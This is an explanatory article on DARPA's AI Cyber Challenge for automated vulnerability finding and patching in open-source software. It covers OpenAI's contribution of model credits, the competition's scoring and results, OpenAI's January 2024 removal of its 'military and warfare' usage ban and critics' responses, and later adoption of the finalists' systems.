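# OpenAI's part in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and its policy on military use

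## The AI Cyber Challenge and what OpenAI gave to it

The AI Cyber Challenge, or AIxCC, was a public competition to build programs that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency of the US Defense Department, ran it from August 2023 to August 2025, and the government's health research agency, ARPA-H, joined as a partner. Four AI companies supported it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI's financial contribution was modest, but the company later cited this work when explaining why it had dropped its ban on military uses of its models.

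### The problem DARPA chose

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, reuse and change. Volunteers write much of it, and companies and governments build on their work. When it announced the competition, DARPA (2023) cited a Linux Foundation estimate that open-source code is part of roughly 80% of modern software stacks, including those in phones, cars and electrical grids. Banks, hospitals and utilities also depend on it.

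A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could exploit, and a patch is a code change that removes it while keeping the software working. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) cites a 2021 estimate that fixing a critical vulnerability takes 205 days on average. Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the US health department, gave 491 days for health care and 60 to 90 days for most other industries, according to CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*. These figures aren't very consistent, so they are best read as rough estimates, but on any of them an attacker who learns of a flaw has months to exploit it.

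DARPA's proposed remedy was the cyber reasoning system, a program that searches software for vulnerabilities and repairs them without human intervention. The agency had tried something similar in its Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by finalists and organizers, explains that the older contest centered on exploiting compiled programs on a special operating system. AIxCC used real open-source projects written in C and Java. It also gave the teams large language models, which the earlier competitors did not have. These models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can read and write code.

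### From the launch to the final

DARPA announced the competition on August 9, 2023, at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, and named the four companies as collaborators that would supply technology and expertise. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America’s Critical Software* (2023) put the prizes at almost $20 million, with a further $7 million for small businesses. At the launch, DARPA expected up to five finalists. By the time of its *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024), it expected up to seven, and the prizes totaled $29.5 million, including the money for small businesses.

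That money went out in three stages. In March 2024, DARPA awarded $1 million each to seven small businesses based on written proposals (DARPA, 2024). Government experts had scored the proposals for feasibility, technical approach and plans for open-source release. Four of the seven (Trail of Bits, Shellphish, Lacrosse and 42-b3yond-6ug) later reached the final. Teams that did not win an award at this stage could still compete, with the same access to the companies' resources.

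The semifinal took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference also held in Las Vegas. The Record's *DARPA awards $14 million to semifinal winners of AI code review competition* lists 39 teams, while Zhang and colleagues count 42 entrants. The systems worked on altered versions of widely used software, including the Linux kernel and the database engine SQLite. Seven teams won $2 million each and advanced to the final.

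Semifinalists could use only language models from an approved list. Their systems had no internet access, and every request to a language model had to pass through a single relay, run by the organizers, that connected to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's Azure service. DARPA barred models that teams had trained or tuned themselves because it wanted to learn what its collaborators' general-purpose models could do. It relaxed this rule for the final and let teams bring their own models if they released them openly.

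The finalists had about a year to improve their systems. After three unscored practice rounds, the scored round opened on June 26, 2025, and DARPA announced the results at DEF CON on August 8. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. Trail of Bits took $3 million and Theori $1.5 million.

### How the final worked

When the scored round opened, the organizers cut off the teams' access to the cloud accounts where their systems ran, so nobody could steer a system or restart one that had crashed. The systems then ran for about 143 hours on tasks that the organizers sent automatically.

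DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) describes two kinds of task. In a full scan, the system had to find and fix flaws in a whole code base, as a developer might want before a release. In a delta scan, it received a code base and a proposed change, and only flaws introduced or exposed by the change counted. An old flaw in dormant code would count if the change activated that code. According to Zhang and colleagues, there were 16 full scans and 32 delta scans among the scored tasks, drawn from 24 open-source projects.

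The organizers had planted most of the flaws themselves, and DARPA calls these "synthetic" vulnerabilities. A system that could demonstrate a real vulnerability, one already present in the software, earned points on the same terms.

Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models during the scored round. Submissions made after either budget ran out did not count.

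Systems demonstrated a flaw mainly by submitting a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that triggers the flaw and makes the software fail. For example, an imaginary photo program might reserve space for a 100-character caption but copy in whatever caption the file contains. A system that noticed this could prove the flaw by producing a picture with a 5,000-character caption that crashes the program every time. A proof earned 2 points if submitted at the start of the task, and its value fell steadily to 1 point at the deadline.

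The program's maintainers now know that something is wrong, but they still have to find the faulty line, write a fix and check that nothing else breaks. A patch that tests the caption's length before copying it saves them most of that work. Such a patch earned 6 points at the start of the window and 3 at the deadline, so halfway through, the picture would have earned 1.5 points and the patch 4.5. Zhang and colleagues explain that submissions were weighted more heavily the more developer time they saved.

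The patch had to fix the flaw and keep the software working. The organizers tested the software's normal functions with every patch, so removing captions altogether would stop the crash but score nothing. They also tried each patch against all the crashing inputs they held for that flaw, including those from rival teams, so rejecting only captions of exactly 5,000 characters would not help either.

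Systems could earn smaller amounts of points by judging whether a bug report was accurate. Linking a proof, a patch and a report that concerned the same flaw earned up to 7 points if the links were right and lost points if they were wrong. DARPA then multiplied each task's score by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of a team's submissions that were accurate. A team lost about 6% of its points if half its submissions were accurate, and about 66% if only a tenth were.

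### What OpenAI contributed

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), published with the results, gives the fullest account of the donations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each donated $350,000 in model credits, or $50,000 for each of the seven finalists, to help the teams develop their systems for the final. These credits were prepaid use of the companies' AI models, not cash. The three companies also provided technical support. Microsoft gave the teams Azure credits for the semifinal and lent expertise to organizers and competitors throughout the competition.

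OpenAI gave each team $50,000 in credits, and gifts from two other companies brought the total to $150,000 per team. In the scored round, a team could spend at most $50,000 on models from all providers together. Teams presumably spent some of the difference on development and practice. It is less clear how far the donated credits also paid for the scored round. Under DARPA's scoring guide, the organizers paid for cloud computing, but for the models the guide mentions only that they supplied the access keys. The seven teams together used just $82,000 worth of models in that round, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

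For the semifinal, it is unclear whether each company gave every team $5,000 in credits or whether $5,000 was the combined sum. In March 2025 DARPA (2025) referred to "the $5,000 in credits" that the four companies "provided to each team". By August it had taken Microsoft out of that group and mentioned its Azure credits separately, but the wording was still ambiguous. Two pages on the competition's website, DARPA's *Anthropic* and DARPA's *Google*, suggest that the sum was per company, since each of those companies offers $5,000 of its own credits to every qualifying team. A search did not find a matching page for OpenAI, but its terms were probably similar.

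If OpenAI gave $5,000 to each of about 40 semifinalists, its total rises by some $200,000 to around $550,000. If three companies split the $5,000, the total is closer to $415,000. Both totals count the credits at face value. The cost to OpenAI was probably lower, since serving a model normally costs less than its list price and teams may not have used all their credits.

Some press reports differ from DARPA's account. Sabin (2025), in *New competition spawns a lifeline for critical infrastructure security*, an Axios newsletter, reported that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each provided more than $1 million in credits. CyberScoop gave the $350,000 figure but counted Microsoft among the donors. DARPA's account deserves more weight because the agency ran the competition, published the same figure and the same three donors in March and again in August 2025, and gave a per-team amount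 that equals $350,000 when multiplied by the number of teams. The Axios figure may be a misreading of the combined gift, since three donations of $350,000 make $1.05 million.

DARPA mentions OpenAI's technical support in both announcements but doesn't describe it, and a search found no other account of what OpenAI's staff did. Engineers could have worked alongside the teams, or the support could have been little more than help with accounts and usage limits.

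### A donation, not a military contract

A search found no record of DARPA paying OpenAI for its part in the competition. This does not prove that no payment took place, but the public information about the arrangement also suggests there was none. DARPA defines collaborators in the competition's rules as entities that have signed a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement with the agency, and it lists OpenAI as a collaborator on the competition's home page. Under such an agreement, a federal laboratory and an outside partner pool their resources for a research project. The governing statute, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, lets the government contribute staff, services and equipment to the partner, but not funds. The search did not find OpenAI's own agreement, so its terms are unknown. Such an agreement also would not rule out a separate payment. For example, if the organizers bought some model use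 at list price for the scored round, part of that money would have gone to OpenAI, as it would from any customer.

The prize money could not go to OpenAI either. The rules barred collaborators from entering a team, joining one or sponsoring one.

Under a military contract, the Defense Department pays a supplier, sets out what it wants, and uses the result for its own purposes. In AIxCC, OpenAI instead gave model access to university researchers and private companies, who had to follow its terms of service and could use the credits only for the competition. The finalists then had to publish their systems under an open-source license, so the Defense Department had no more right to them than anyone else.

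The contest was still connected to the military. A Defense Department agency designed it and paid for most of it, and chose software for its importance to national security as well as to industry and the public. When DARPA named OpenAI as a collaborator in August 2023, OpenAI's usage policy still listed "military and warfare" among the banned uses. The teams' access to the collaborators' resources began on March 29, 2024, eleven weeks after OpenAI removed those words.

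## OpenAI's reasons for dropping its military ban, and its critics' reply

On January 10, 2024, OpenAI rewrote its usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with its models, and removed "military and warfare" from the list of banned uses without announcing the deletion. When reporters noticed, the company first said the rewrite was meant to make the rules clearer, and only later mentioned its work with DARPA.

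### The old wording and the new

The old policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed examples. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) quotes two of them, "weapons development" and "military and warfare". *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which builds a safety test from the policy, puts infrastructure and self-harm under the same heading.

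The ban was a contract term for companies and developers, because OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) incorporated the usage policy and allowed OpenAI to suspend or cut off a customer for repeated or material violations. OpenAI's opposition to military use also predated the 2023 text. Shoker, who led the company's geopolitics team for about three years, recalls in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that there was "a complete prohibition on military use" when she joined in 2021.

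The new text includes an instruction not to "harm yourself or others", with developing or using weapons as an example, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*, which broke the story. It also prohibits injuring people, destroying property and unauthorized activities that breach the security of a service or system. The last rule was not a problem for teams in the AI Cyber Challenge, because their programs were breaking software that the organizers had supplied for that purpose.

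The old and new rules differ mainly on military work that doesn't involve weapons. Using a model to summarize an army office's maintenance records would seemingly have broken the old rule, but none of these new examples covers it.

The deletion was easy to miss because so much else changed at once. In a changelog still included in its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it made the January 2024 edit to be "clearer" and offer "more service-specific guidance". Bai (2024) summarized the rewrite in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms. Bai describes the new universal rules as the existing restrictions, reworded and with examples added, and does not mention the military.

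### OpenAI's explanations, in order

In The Intercept's article, published on Friday, January 12, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said the company wanted "universal principles" that were easy to remember, now that ordinary users could build their own versions of ChatGPT. He wrote that "Don't harm others" was broad but easy to grasp. He declined to say whether the rule against harm covered all military use, but he repeated the examples and said they applied to the military too.

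OpenAI cited its DARPA work in a later statement, which Engadget added to *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* on the morning of January 14. OpenAI said that some "national security use cases" fit its mission, and gave the example of working with DARPA to encourage new tools for securing open-source software. It said it was "not clear" whether the old policy, which used the word "military", would have allowed such work, and that the update was meant to provide "clarity and the ability to have these discussions". The Intercept updated its article on January 16 with a similar message from Felix. The Washington Times (2024) asked whether DARPA had violated the old rules, and received the same statement rather than a yes or no.

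Also on January 16, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, discussed the change at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In an interview reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), she said the company had previously had "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", which many people thought ruled out uses that OpenAI would welcome. Besides the DARPA competition, she mentioned early talks with the US government about preventing suicide among veterans. Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US military community, noted that she gave no further details of either project. Makanju also said the US had not asked OpenAI to limit its work with foreign militaries, although the company was focusing on American security agencies for now.

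These explanations can all be true, since a company can tidy up a document and relax a rule in the same edit. But readability is a weak reason for deleting "military and warfare", which was already short and clear.

The descriptions of the ban as "not clear" and "essentially a blanket prohibition" are also hard to reconcile. If the ban was close to total, OpenAI had agreed in August 2023 to support something its own rules forbade. If it was unclear, the company could have clarified it without removing it. Makanju's remark that "many people thought" the ban covered such work is one way to reconcile the two, because a rule can deter people even when it was never meant to apply to them.

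### The case for the new rule

OpenAI's best argument is that its policy should prohibit harmful acts rather than exclude a type of customer. Taken literally, the old ban treated a Defense Department project to repair a database engine used by hospitals the same as a project to guide missiles. A rule against harm distinguishes between the two, and applies equally to a private company or a lone user who wants to hurt someone. Refusing the repair project would not have made anyone safer, and could have left flaws in software that civilians depend on.

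Makanju also made a political argument in Davos, that "democracies need to be in the lead on this technology". If that is right, a company that refuses all work with a democratic government's armed forces is also responsible for the harm its refusal does.

The published rules of two other companies supporting the competition also prohibited harmful uses. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in effect from September 15 of that year, had no general ban on military customers. It prohibited designing, marketing, distributing or using weapons and other systems meant to cause loss of human life. Its clause on covertly tracking or surveilling people also barred "battlefield management applications".

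Google had promised in 2018 not to design or deploy AI for weapons, but said it would keep working with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity and veterans' healthcare. Makanju chose the same two examples almost six years later. In a companion post for cloud customers, Google accepted that it would have to pass up some government contracts.

The available Microsoft document, the *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, dates from after January 2024. It covers Microsoft's resale of OpenAI's models and requires customers to obey the law, follow Microsoft's acceptable use policy, and stay within the uses they declared when they applied.

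OpenAI's old rule was stricter than Anthropic's or Google's, at least on paper, and the rewrite brought it closer to theirs. Anthropic's rule remained stricter in one respect, because it also covered software for managing a battlefield, which is not necessarily a weapon.

### What the critics objected to

Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on machine-learning safety, told The Intercept that OpenAI had shifted its emphasis from safety to legality. She said the old policy clearly disallowed military activity, while the new one stressed "flexibility and compliance with the law". Making weapons and waging war are often lawful, so a customer could obey the law and still do dangerous things. Because language models produce false statements and reproduce biases, she expected military operations that relied on them to be imprecise and to kill more civilians. She had earlier written a paper with OpenAI researchers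 that flagged the risk of military use, so the company knew of the problem.

Khlaaf's point goes a little too far on weapons, because the new text still banned developing or using them even where the law allowed it. Her point is stronger for planning, logistics and intelligence work, because OpenAI had removed the only words that plainly applied to it.

At the time, Khlaaf was an engineering director at Trail of Bits, which later finished second in the AI Cyber Challenge and evidently had no objection to working with DARPA. Her remarks were about the use of language models in war, not the repair of open-source code, so a person could consistently support the competition and oppose the deletion of the ban.

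Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, called the new wording vague and asked how OpenAI planned to enforce it. She also found the timing notable, given the use of AI in targeting in Gaza.

Enforcement had been doubtful under the old wording too. In March 2023, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite images for the military and the spy agencies, talked publicly about combining his agency's work with something like ChatGPT. When The Intercept asked how OpenAI would apply its ban, a spokesperson sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further (*Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?*, 2023). Myers West told The Intercept at the time that the episode showed "the weakness of leaving it to companies to police themselves".

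The old ban was therefore clear but not dependably enforced. Its clarity still had some value, because a journalist who found a military customer using ChatGPT in 2023 could point to an apparent violation. After OpenAI rewrote the policy, the journalist would also have to show that the use caused harm.

Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who has studied AI since the 1970s, thought that the move from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left OpenAI room to support military operations as long as its products did not directly involve weapons development, narrowly defined. She considered that distinction disingenuous because a weapon works as part of a larger system that includes command and control.

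For example, a model could sort drone footage, rank possible targets and draft the order to strike. An officer would then approve the order, and a crew would fire the missile. The attack would have depended on the model, even though the model had neither built nor fired a weapon. OpenAI could answer that its rule against injuring others covers this case. But Felix had declined to say how much military activity that rule covered, so customers and critics could not be sure.

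A few months later, The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* described a real proposal that raised the same problem. In October 2023, a Microsoft employee had suggested in a presentation at a Defense Department training seminar that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, could help train battle management systems. These programs give commanders a picture of the fighting and help them coordinate artillery and air strikes. Microsoft told The Intercept that it had not begun any such work. OpenAI said that it had no part in the pitch and had sold no tools to the Defense Department. Suchman argued that supplying the images would still mean "contributing to preparation for warfighting".

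Shoker, writing in 2026 after leaving OpenAI, calls the 2024 language "light on specifics, to put it mildly". She argues that AI companies keep their military policies vague so their leaders can preserve "optionality". She presents this as opinion based on public reporting, but OpenAI had often asked her for feedback on these policies, so her judgment carries more weight than an outsider's.

### Whether the DARPA work required the change

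The old ban arguably covered work on the challenge, because DARPA is part of the Defense Department and the policy named the military without making exceptions for defensive or unclassified work. Since the ban was part of the contract, a cautious team might have worried about building its entry on OpenAI's models. The timing also fits, because the teams did not get access to the companies' resources until March 2024. OpenAI may have wanted to settle its rules before anyone relied on them.

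But the old policy can also be read more narrowly. It listed "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm, and repairing a flaw in a database engine carries no such risk. The same heading covered infrastructure. If everything under it had been banned outright, a contest to protect the software behind water systems and electrical grids would have been suspect on infrastructure grounds too, but OpenAI mentioned only the word "military" as a source of doubt.

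Stars and Stripes notes that OpenAI had also announced its part in the competition five months before it changed the rule. If its lawyers saw a conflict then, they did not consider it serious enough to delay the announcement.

Even if the conflict was real, a one-sentence exception for defensive security research on open-source software would have solved it by allowing the DARPA work. Anthropic's policy already banned law enforcement uses in general but listed exceptions for US agencies, such as accounting, summarizing documents and analyzing data to find missing people. By November 2026, OpenAI itself had a procedure for granting case-by-case exceptions to approved partners.

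The DARPA work was therefore a good reason to amend the ban, but it does not explain why OpenAI deleted the ban altogether. A wider purpose fits the deletion better. OpenAI's statement referred to "the ability to have these discussions", which sounds more like a reference to future projects than to one competition already under way. The company had also given a presentation at the October 2023 seminar, where AI firms told the Defense Department what they could offer.

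The Information observed in January 2024 that the narrower rule could open up the lucrative defense market, including work such as helping analysts interpret data or writing software. OpenAI later signed military contracts of its own, but these are only weak evidence of what its leaders intended at the time of the change.

### The Pentagon's access through Microsoft

In March 2026 WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models in 2023, while the ban was still in place. It reportedly used Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for selling access to the models. According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, which relays the report, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the service became available to the US government in 2023 and said that Microsoft's own terms of service applied to it.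 The spokesperson did not say when the Pentagon gained access.

Parts of this were public at the time. In June 2023, Microsoft announced that federal, state and local agencies using its government cloud could now use GPT-4 and GPT-3, and it suggested uses such as summarizing logs and field reports. According to an article on Data Center Knowledge that month, the Defense Technical Information Center, a part of the Defense Department that collects and shares military research, planned to experiment with the models through the new service. This was far from combat, but it was military use in the ordinary sense.

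In April 2024, before WIRED's report, Microsoft told The Intercept that its own usage policies would apply if the Pentagon used any OpenAI tool under a contract with Microsoft. By that account, OpenAI's ban bound only its direct customers, and a military office could avoid it by buying the same model from Microsoft. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft might have let OpenAI object, but there is no public sign that it did.

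Even Microsoft, the seller, could have had difficulty checking what its government customers did. It recommended that they apply to have data logging switched off. If Microsoft approved the request, it stopped keeping records of the customer's questions and the models' answers.

This somewhat weakens the critics' case, because the ban OpenAI removed had never covered one of the main routes by which the military could use its models. It also weakens OpenAI's case, because the Defense Department could try GPT-4 on harmless tasks without the ban being lifted. Even the competition had a possible way around the ban, since the relay that carried the semifinalists' requests also connected to Azure. But OpenAI did need to lift or amend the ban to sell directly to the military without breaking its own published rules.

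## What the competition achieved and how far OpenAI's models contributed

In the scored round of 2025, the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities the organizers had planted, and patched 43 of them. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, followed by Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. All seven systems used OpenAI's models, which accounted for about a quarter of the teams' spending on language models in that round.

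### The planted vulnerabilities

In the semifinal of August 2024, the systems found 22 of 59 planted vulnerabilities (37%) and patched 15 (25%). DARPA (2024) reported that they found flaws in all five software projects and patched some in four. In the final, systems found 86% of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 68%. DARPA's program manager, Andrew Carney, said in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the average time to produce a patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes.

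Some of this improvement came from changes in the contest. The finalists had newer models and much larger budgets, and 30 of the 63 flaws lay in code changes that the organizers pointed out to the systems. According to Zhang and colleagues, the semifinal also credited a patch only if the same system had first proved that the flaw existed. The final dropped this condition.

Published percentages for the final differ because DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws, which gave rates of 77% found and 61% patched. The competition's administrator later corrected the total to 63. In its corrected article, DARPA wrote that teams patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified", but the 43 patches are 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 that the teams found.

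DARPA also gave an average cost of about $152 per task, but Carney counted any successful proof, patch, bug-report assessment or bundle of linked submissions as a task. The cost per patched flaw was higher. The seven teams spent $359,000 in the round, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws, although much of that paid for rival teams to work on the same flaws. Trail of Bits spent $39,600 and patched 19 flaws, or about $2,100 each (Trail of Bits, 2025). None of these figures includes the cost of the two years of engineering beforehand.

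### The real vulnerabilities

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, but published counts range from 18 to 27. DARPA reported 18 when it announced the results in August 2025, six in C programs and twelve in Java, along with 11 patches. The affected project's maintainers had found and fixed one of the six C flaws at about the same time. Zhang and colleagues later used the organizers' database and counted 25 distinct flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched.

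The figure of 27 comes from the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) brought in to handle the disclosures. In *Hack to the Future*, OSTIF's Helen Woeste writes that engineers at the security firm Ada Logics reproduced all 27 candidate issues.

None of these accounts explains why the numbers differ. DARPA's count was probably an early one, since Carney's slides said more information would follow once disclosure was complete. The difference between 25 and 27 may come from grouping, because two reports with the same cause could count as two issues but one flaw.

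Some of the 27 were not security problems. For example, the maintainers of Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, warn users to expect any kind of exception, so an input that merely causes one is not a vulnerability by their standards. Code changes had removed other issues before anyone reported them, and an existing testing service had already found one. Woeste doesn't say how many remained, so 27 is best read as the number of reproducible bugs, somewhat fewer of which were security flaws.

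### What separated the teams

Every finalist relied on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it fail. The teams then added language models in different ways:

- **Team Atlanta** built three separate bug-finding systems, so that one fault would not stop them all, and eight patching agents. In such an agent, a model reads the code, tries a fix and reacts to the result.
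- **Trail of Bits** split the job into small, fixed steps and used mid-tier models only where conventional tools did badly.
- **Theori** gave its models the most freedom. Its system started from suspicious pieces of code and could submit a patch without first proving that the flaw existed.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but stopped gaining points about halfway through. The likely cause was a challenge based on the network analyzer Wireshark, which filled about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. Lacrosse's system never recovered after its main scheduling machine ran out of memory.

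42-b3yond-6ug is perhaps the clearest case. It found 41 planted flaws and Team Atlanta found 43, according to the scoreboard in *ATLANTIS*, the winner's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025). But 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how it submitted its work, earning 14.2 to Team Atlanta's 171. Accuracy also mattered, as Theori would have finished second without the penalty for its many wrong submissions.

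The planted flaws were also not especially hard. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 with ordinary fuzzing and no language model. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Given the crashing inputs, two simple patching agents correctly fixed 31 and 33 flaws. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied such standard techniques reliably would have placed in the top three.

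The same test gives the best evidence that language models helped. Six of the seven systems each found 7 to 16 flaws that fuzzing alone had missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit this largely to the models. Most of these flaws lay in a code change supplied by the organizers, which a model could read and reason about. Triggering the others required input in a strict format, such as a PDF containing a form, which random alteration almost never produces.

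Patches were less dependable. About 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were faulty, though both were among the more accurate teams. A bad patch can stop the crash and pass the automatic tests while breaking something else. In the researchers' own trials, one such patch for an image library produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures.

Many of the people who wrote the paper competed for Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain or Lacrosse, and others work for Kudu Dynamics, which organized the competition for DARPA. A gift from Team Atlanta also helped to fund the study. Despite these ties, the paper reports findings that reflect poorly on the contest and its winner, Team Atlanta. Standard techniques could have reached the top three, and Team Atlanta's system failed on every Apache POI challenge. The paper's scores and spending figures come from the organizers' records.

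### OpenAI's share of the work

Zhang and colleagues list what each team spent on each company's models in the scored round. The amounts are rounded to the nearest hundred dollars, so the shares for the three lowest-scoring teams are rough.

| Team | Points | OpenAI | Anthropic | All models | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $6,600 | $20,000 | $29,400 | 22% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $600 | $20,600 | $21,100 | 3% |
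| Theori | 210.7 | $8,200 | $3,100 | $11,500 | 71% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $3,100 | $7,500 | $12,200 | 25% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $400 | $2,600 | $2,900 | 14% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $400 | $700 | $1,100 | 36% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $400 | $300 | $600 | 67% |
| Total | | $19,700 | $54,800 | $78,800 | 25% |

Anthropic received about 70% of the money, and Google received nearly all of the remaining 5% or so. The total is slightly below the $82,000 DARPA announced, and neither source explains the difference.

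Carney's slides also list the three models that each team used most. OpenAI's models fill 13 of the 21 places and Anthropic's fill the other eight, which is a different picture from the spending figures. Team Atlanta's top three were all OpenAI models, although the team spent three times as much on Anthropic's. The slides don't define "used", but if it means the number of requests, the teams may have sent OpenAI's models many short, cheap requests and Anthropic's fewer, more expensive ones.

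Inexpensive model requests can still be valuable. Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025) names OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the preferred model for the team's patching program. The team spent only about $600 on OpenAI's models, but patches earned it 101 of its 219 points. Team Atlanta similarly found that small models such as GPT-4o-mini often outperformed larger ones on its tasks.

Spending in the final also excludes development, which OpenAI's $350,000 in donated credits were meant to support. Shellphish used more than 10 billion OpenAI tokens (the word fragments that models process) over two years, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Open AI 10 Billion Tokens*. Its roughly $400 of spending in the final poorly reflects how much it relied on the company, especially since the team later reported setting its model budget incorrectly. Kim and colleagues at Team Atlanta had set aside about $20,100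 for OpenAI's models and $21,900 for Anthropic's, but the team spent a third of the OpenAI money and most of the Anthropic money.

These figures measure the use of OpenAI's models but not their effect. Measuring the effect would require running the same systems on the same flaws with and without the models, and nobody has published such an experiment. Zhang and colleagues considered it too expensive to move all seven systems onto one platform and test their parts separately.

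The closest substitute is Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). The team gave the same 63 flaws to ten combinations of coding tools and newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The best combinations fixed about 45 flaws correctly and the weakest about 36. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly better than its predecessor, but other differences between models were smaller. Each combination ran only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

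If the companies' models performed as similarly in 2025 as they did in the retest, the teams could probably have replaced OpenAI's without losing many points. Most teams already sent their requests through software that could switch between providers, though Theori would have had the most to rebuild. But the retest used later models and covered only patching, so it doesn't settle the question. The credits may have mattered more than the choice of model, since they let university teams experiment on a scale they might not have paid for themselves.

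### From the contest to everyday use

Four teams released their code on the day of the results, and AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* now links to all seven systems. But *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the systems remained "largely unusable outside their original teams" because they depended on a cloud setup that DARPA had shut down. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines. Trail of Bits, however, released a version of its system, Buttercup, that runs on a laptop.

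To solve this problem, Chin and colleagues, most of them from Team Atlanta's group at Georgia Tech, built OSS-CRS, a framework for running the finalists' systems on an ordinary computer and combining their parts. They moved Team Atlanta's bug finders onto it and ran them on eight open-source projects, with one machine and a model budget of $50 per run. The system found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them severe. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that the total had reached 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects by April 2026.

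That month OpenSSF, part of the Linux Foundation, took in OSS-CRS under its AI security working group. A smaller OpenSSF group looks after the cyber reasoning systems. By April 20 it had connected all the finalists' bug finders to the framework but still needed a way to sort their findings before using them on real projects, according to OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026).

DARPA also set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and earned $830,000. Some of the best evidence that maintainers found such reports useful comes from the Fuzzing Brain team, which counts 62 discoveries in 26 projects since the contest and lists 43 as confirmed by maintainers and 36 as fixed.

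Critical infrastructure, the sector that DARPA most wanted to protect, has been slower to adopt the technology. Theori's Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" critical infrastructure organizations. Some thought their own security staff were enough, and others were interested but could not get permission. Trail of Bits had more success with medical devices in a project with the US health department, but had to build a new system for the project.

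The finalists say their tools are much cheaper than the newest commercial models. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits said a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on Claude and get little useful information back. He has a stake in the comparison, and users of the open-source systems still have to pay for models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The $50 runs show a search can be cheap, but they were not a direct comparison with a newer model working alone.

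Newer models have also taken over some of the work that the finalists had to do by hand. In June 2026 Trail of Bits joined OpenAI's security initiative, Daybreak, in a project to repair open-source software. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was told to look for remotely exploitable bugs, but not how to find them. It set up a complete fuzzing lab in under a day, which Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) estimates would have taken an expert two to three weeks. OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) for July 13 list things that such agents can do and OSS-CRS cannot, including choosing their own targets and carrying knowledge from one project to another.

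### Finding flaws is now easier than fixing them

In its first week, the project with OpenAI found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 code changes across 19 software projects, and maintainers accepted 37. Trail of Bits concluded that finding bugs had become the easy part. It is harder to confirm that a bug is real, judge how serious it is and write a fix that the maintainer will accept, and volunteers often have to do this work themselves. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty after AI-written reports overwhelmed them.

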